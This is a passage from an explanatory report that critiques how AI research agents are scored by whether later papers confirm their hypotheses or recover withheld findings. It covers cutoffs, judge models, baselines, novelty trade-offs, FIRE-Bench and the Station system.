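| A second judge, GPT-5, agrees | 18 | 17% |

The third row accounts for preprints. For 13 of the matches, Choi had only a journal or conference publication date, so the paper may have been online before the cutoff. Choi doesn't say how many of the 18 matches that GPT-5 confirmed are among the 27 with reliable dates. Depending on the overlap, between about 5% and 17% of the hypotheses pass both checks.

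GPT-5 rejected all seven matches on which o3's votes had been split, and 15 of the 33 on which they had been unanimous. There are no human labels to show which judge was right. GPT-5 was also given only the hypotheses that o3 had accepted, and it might have found matches among the other 63. So 17% is the share of hypotheses that both judges accepted, and GPT-5's hit rate could have been higher if it had judged all of them.

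Choi also asked o3 to compare each of the 103 hypotheses with papers on a different AI topic, and o3 accepted only one. This shows that o3 doesn't accept everything, but the test is easy. A harder test would use papers on the same topic that Choi had found for other hypotheses.

Choi's test has no random baseline and no plain-prompt baseline. As the closest substitute, Choi removed the list of gaps from the prompt in an experiment on three topics. Without the list, 13 of 32 hypotheses matched later papers, compared with 13 of 36 with it. The difference could easily be chance (p = 0.70), so there is no sign that the list, the system's most distinctive feature, helped.

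The base rate of matches could be quite high in a field as busy as AI. ShadowMiner also writes a broad statement of the problem each hypothesis is meant to solve, and later papers matched 41 of these 53 statements (77%). In Mao's astronomy test, later papers engaged with 73% of random questions. If even 20% of random hypotheses about AI matched under o3's rules, ShadowMiner's lift would be less than 2.

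Results also varied by topic, from 17% for efficient inference (running models with less compute) to 67% for models that handle images as well as text. Choi therefore calculated the confidence interval by resampling whole topics, which gives 28% to 50%. This interval is wider than the usual method would give and reflects the uncertainty better, but it accounts only for the choice of topics, not for disagreement between judges.

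Choi reports nearly all of these problems but has not released the code or data, so nobody else can relabel the matches.

### Models with unequal chances to score

The developers of DiscoveryRSI trained a model with 27 billion parameters on records of AI agents developing biomedical hypotheses. They then compared its hypotheses with those of larger models. As mentioned earlier, their definition of a hit is loose, because the later paper only has to offer something useful for developing or testing the hypothesis. The comparison has a more serious problem, which is that the models didn't get the same amount of later literature. All the scoring periods ended on 14 October 2026, but they started at different times:

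| Model | Hits | Rate | Scoring starts | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiscoveryRSI-27B | 74 of 1,176 | 6.3% | April 2025 | 18 months |
| DeepSeek V4.1 | 14 of 257 | 5.4% | September 2026 | 1 month |
| GLM-5.3 | 1 of 36 | 2.8% | August 2026 | 2 months |
| GPT models | 59 of 2,341 | 2.5% | exact dates by version | not stated |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3 of 131 | 2.3% | May 2026 | 5 months |

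If hits built up steadily over time, Claude (2.3% in five months) would rank slightly ahead of DiscoveryRSI (6.3% in 18 months), and DeepSeek would rank far ahead of both. Hits don't build up that evenly, so this calculation can't give the true ranking, but the published ranking isn't reliable either.

A word filter also distorted the results. Before the judge model saw a hypothesis, software looked for the closest later paper and counted the hypothesis as a miss if the two texts shared fewer than three words, not counting common ones such as "the".

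| Step | DiscoveryRSI-27B | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses written | 1,176 | 131 |
| Passed the word filter | 355 (30.2%) | 15 (11.5%) |
| Hits | 74 | 3 |
| Hits as a share of those that passed | 20.8% | 20.0% |

Almost all of the difference between the two models therefore arises at the filter. (The 20.0% is very uncertain because it is based on only 15 hypotheses; its 95% interval runs from about 7% to 45%.) The longer scoring period probably helped DiscoveryRSI at this step too, because the filter had more papers to choose from.

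The format of Claude's proposals also mattered. Half of them were longer than about 41,000 characters, but the filter read only the first 6,000 and the judge only the first 2,500. Notes on sources and revisions could take up that space. When the developers ran the filter on the proposals' titles instead, 95 of Claude's 131 passed. If a fifth of those were hits, Claude's rate would be about 15%, more than twice DiscoveryRSI's. But nobody judged the additional proposals that passed, and DiscoveryRSI's might also have done better with titles. *DiscoveryRSI* reports the filter problem, though its abstract still says that the model "largely" outperforms the others.

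The result is less precise than it looks because the 1,176 hypotheses are versions, and several can come from successive revisions of one idea. Across all the models, 903 versions were labeled using only 145 separate judgments, or about six versions per judgment. At that average, the 74 hits would come from about a dozen judgments. Even if every version were independent, the difference from Claude could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

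DiscoveryRSI's rate also varied by subject, from 16.9% for drug targets to 2.3% for clinical and population health, and the mix of subjects differed between models.

Qwen3.8-27B, the model the developers started from, would have been the most useful baseline because it would have shown whether their training helped. They scored a Qwen baseline but left it out of the published comparison. They scored their own model on papers from April 2025 onward, a date they describe as a "provisional family proxy" and not a known training cutoff. If Qwen's training data ran later than that, it could have included some of the papers used to score their model.

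### Why original hypotheses get fewer hits

All three tests give some evidence that more original hypotheses do worse. The evidence is clearest in the work of Tao and colleagues, who also tested a variant that labels each change in the literature, for instance as a contradiction or a newly filled gap, before writing hypotheses. GPT-4o rated originality on a ten-point scale.

| Method | Originality | Hit rate |
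|---|---|---|
| Main system | 4.20 | 5.8% |
| Plain prompt | 4.77 | 3.0% |
| Variant that labels changes | 5.64 | 1.4% |

Part of this pattern may come from the scoring threshold. A hypothesis counted as a hit if the judge gave its match with a later paper at least 6 out of 10. The variant's hypotheses had higher best-match scores on average than the main system's (4.58 against 3.90), but those scores clustered between 4 and 5. With a lower threshold, the variant might have outperformed the main system. The originality ratings are only a rough guide, because GPT-4o saw each hypothesis and its citations but didn't search for earlier work.

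The gap between hypotheses prompted by similar conclusions (3.8%) and those prompted by contradictions (0.8%) would fit the same pattern, since an idea that several groups are approaching is likely to appear soon and isn't very original. But these numbers don't agree with the detailed results in the appendix to Tao and colleagues' paper. There, all 12 of the variant's hits come from five kinds of prompt other than similar conclusions, and contradictions account for one hit in 156 hypotheses. The 3.8% can't be the best rate for the main system either, because that system's overall rate is 5.8%. The apparent conflict with Mao's test, in which contradictions led to the best questions, therefore rests on weak evidence.

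In Choi's test, a panel of three language models compared each hypothesis with the three most similar earlier papers and labelled it as existing or new. Later papers matched 12 of the 21 hypotheses labelled existing (57%) and 24 of the 71 labelled new (34%). The difference is not quite significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.054). Choi suggests that existing ideas come from active areas, where another similar paper is likely to appear.

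These figures leave out eight hypotheses because of a dating mistake. When a database gave only a paper's year, the software assumed 1 January, so a paper from later in 2026 could be treated as if it came out on the cutoff date. Such papers got into the novelty check, where they could make a new idea look old. Including the eight hypotheses changes the figures only slightly, to 54% and 34%.

The labels are less stable. When o3 repeated the labelling, it agreed with the panel on only two of the 26 hypotheses that the panel had labelled "existing". With o3's labels, the difference is in the same direction but depends on only four "existing" hypotheses. One model on the panel was released in April 2026, and its training data may have included some of the later papers. If so, it could have labelled a hypothesis "existing" because of the same paper that later counted as its match.

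The panel's quality scores, which combined ratings for soundness, testability, evidence, relevance and novelty, did not help predict which hypotheses later papers would match. The matched hypotheses had scored higher than the rest on some topics and lower on others.

Asking for variety also seemed to lower the match rate. In another experiment, Choi showed GLM-4.7 its earlier proposals and required a clearly different one. Later papers matched 5 of the 24 resulting hypotheses, compared with 12 of 31 when the model answered the same prompt several times independently. That gap could also be chance (p = 0.16).

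*DiscoveryRSI* used a language model to rate hypotheses that a model generated before and after training. Scores for how easily an experiment could refute the hypotheses rose from 4.00 to 6.20 out of 10, but novelty fell from 4.87 to 4.58 and importance from 6.48 to 6.04. Human reviewers gave the trained model and GPT-6 Luna the same score for advancing beyond known work.

The main reasons an original hypothesis might not get a hit are that it is wrong or that nobody has tested it yet. The study of AI-generated laws by Jansen and colleagues gives a rough estimate of how much each reason contributes. Researchers had tested about 24% of the predictions from accurate laws and 6% of those from novel laws, a ratio of about four. Among tested predictions, 90% of those from accurate laws and 61% of those from novel laws were supported, a ratio of only about 1.5. So in that study, the lack of tests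 explains more of the gap in hits between accurate and novel laws than errors do.

Developers who choose between agents by hit rate alone will tend to pick the one that proposes ideas other researchers are already pursuing. Tao and colleagues warn about this in their paper. Their system predicts best when a field is already converging on an idea, which is when another researcher joining in adds the least. Reporting a separate hit rate for each grade of novelty would show the trade-off between hit rate and novelty, provided the grades come from a search of earlier work and not from the agent's own ratings.

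### Rediscovering withheld findings by experiment

In another kind of test, an agent runs experiments to answer a question that scientists have already answered, without being shown their answer. Unlike replication tests in literature-based discovery, this requires the agent to produce evidence. The evaluator doesn't have to wait for later papers, and a finding can't be missing from the answer key merely because nobody studied it.

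*FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can reach the findings of 30 published studies of language models. In one task, the question is how a model's accuracy depends on where the relevant information appears in a long text. The published finding is that accuracy is highest when the information is near the start or the end. The agent gets the question and the datasets but not the original study's design or conclusion. It plans and runs an experiment, then writes up its findings. A language model then splits the agent's conclusion and the published finding into single claims and compares them.

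The score, F1, combines the hit rate with recall:

F1 = 2 × hit rate × recall ÷ (hit rate + recall)

An agent can't get a high F1 by making hundreds of claims, because the wrong ones lower its hit rate. The best agent, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4, averaged 46.7 out of 100, and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5 averaged 41.9. Most of these runs took place in August 2025, so they are weak evidence of what current agents can do.

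One task was based on a study of whether language models give different medical predictions for patients of different races. The study first removed every hint of race from the patients' notes, then added back only a racial label. The agents added labels without removing the other hints, so they couldn't isolate the effect of race, and none scored above 34.2. Across all tasks, most errors came from planning the study or drawing conclusions, with fewer from writing or running code.

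Results also varied a lot between runs. On the task about long texts, one agent averaged 57.0 with a standard deviation of 40.5. A developer could make this agent look very capable by running it several times and reporting only the best run.

An agent could lose points for a valid discovery that the original researchers missed. Wang and colleagues checked for such cases and found that only 5% to 11% of the claims marked wrong were plausible alternatives. Most of the claims marked wrong contradicted the published finding or were unrelated to the question.

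Memory of the published results is harder to rule out. Wang and colleagues compared scores on studies from before and after two models' training cutoffs, within each level of difficulty, and found that scores were not consistently higher on the older studies. But each group contained only one to eight studies. They also argue that an agent that remembers a result must still produce it by experiment. That requirement guards against memory only if the scoring penalises conclusions that the agent's data don't support, but the score compares the agent's written conclusion with the published one.

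#### Newer agents on longer projects

Du and Chung (2026) used newer models and broader questions in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* Their system, Station, simulates a small research community. Six agents, running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, choose their own directions, order experiments and write papers for one another. One agent becomes a supervisor and stops the others from abandoning a project too early. The agents have no internet access or human help.

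Du and Chung divided the findings of three papers presented at a leading machine learning conference into 33 smaller findings, then counted how many appeared, with evidence, in each system's final report. The range for AI Scientist-v2, the successor to Sakana's system, covers versions running on three models.

| Subject of the withheld paper | Station | Codex | AI Scientist-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
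| Planning by a game-playing AI | 75.8% | 6.1% | 6.1–19.2% |
| Patterns in language models' outputs | 70.4% | 33.3% | 32.4–37.0% |
| Memory in recurrent neural networks | 41.9% | 6.7% | 0–11.1% |
| Average | 62.7% | 15.4% | 14.4–20.6% |

Station's 62.7% measures only recall, with no penalty for wrong or irrelevant claims in a report of about 8,000 words, and its questions differ from FIRE-Bench's. The gap between Station's score and FIRE-Bench's 46.7 therefore does not show that agents improved by 16 points.

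Du and Chung asked an author of the planning paper to score six reports without knowing which system had written them. The author and the judge model agreed on 64 of 66 decisions, a much higher rate than in Mao's study. This is probably because a narrow question, such as whether a report shows that the AI revises its plans, is easier to answer than whether later research "substantially settles" something. But the check covered only one of the three papers, and Chung co-wrote that paper.

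The planning paper dates from 2025 and the models came out in 2026, so their training data may have included it. Station and the other systems used largely the same models, so memorization alone can't explain Station's lead, though it may have raised all the scores. A version of Station without the supervisor and the agents' regular self-reviews still recovered 57.9% of the planning findings, so most of Station's advantage comes from other parts of its design.

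In these tests, human researchers had already found a question worth asking. The agents were less good at finding such questions themselves. One of the planning paper's authors rated 24 of the agents' proposals that went beyond the paper's findings and gave three quarters of them 1 or 2 out of 5, mostly because they focused on minor details.

Du and Chung also gave Station two questions that had no withheld answer. One concerned subliminal learning, in which a language model picks up a trait, such as a fondness for cats, from another model's apparently unrelated output. The agents found that the trait transferred best when training adjusted a moderate number of the model's internal directions. A paper by Todd Nief and colleagues, published after the training cutoffs of the agents' models, reported the same pattern.

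This is a real match with later literature, and the agents had experimental evidence for it. But Du and Chung looked through the agents' findings by hand and reported those that seemed new or matched other work. Without the number of findings they looked through, readers can't calculate a hit rate. The match also may not show that the finding holds in general. Du and Chung cite a later post by Lawrence Feng, who says in its title that subliminal learning happens at every such setting, given the right learning rate and enough data. If Feng is right, the agents and the human researchers may both have found a quirk of how they trained their models.

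### A table for reading reported results

The table applies seven questions to the three tests from the start of this section. Readers can ask the same questions about any time-sliced result. The baseline and the denominator are good places to start, because readers can't interpret a hit rate without them, even if the cutoff and the judge are perfect.

| Check | What to look for | Tao and colleagues | Choi | *DiscoveryRSI* |
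|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff | A date no earlier than the model's release | Literature from 2024, model from 2025 | Ten days after release | April 2025, an estimate |
| Window | The same length for every system, fixed in advance | From January 2025, for all methods | About nine months | About 18 months for its own model, 5 for Claude |
| Denominator | Every prediction, with duplicates merged | 5.8% of hypotheses, not 72% of topics | All 103 hypotheses | 1,176 versions, many of them related |
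| Baseline | Random predictions and a plain language model | Plain prompt (3.0%), nothing random | Neither | Other models, but not the original Qwen |
| Judge check | Human labels, and wrong papers from the same field | Two related models, no human labels | GPT-5 confirmed 18 of 40, no human labels | One model, no human labels |
| Novelty check | A search for earlier work behind each hit | Ratings of the text only | Three similar papers per hypothesis, unstable labels | Ratings only |
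| Confidence interval | One that allows for related predictions | None for the hit rate | 28–50%, by topic | None |
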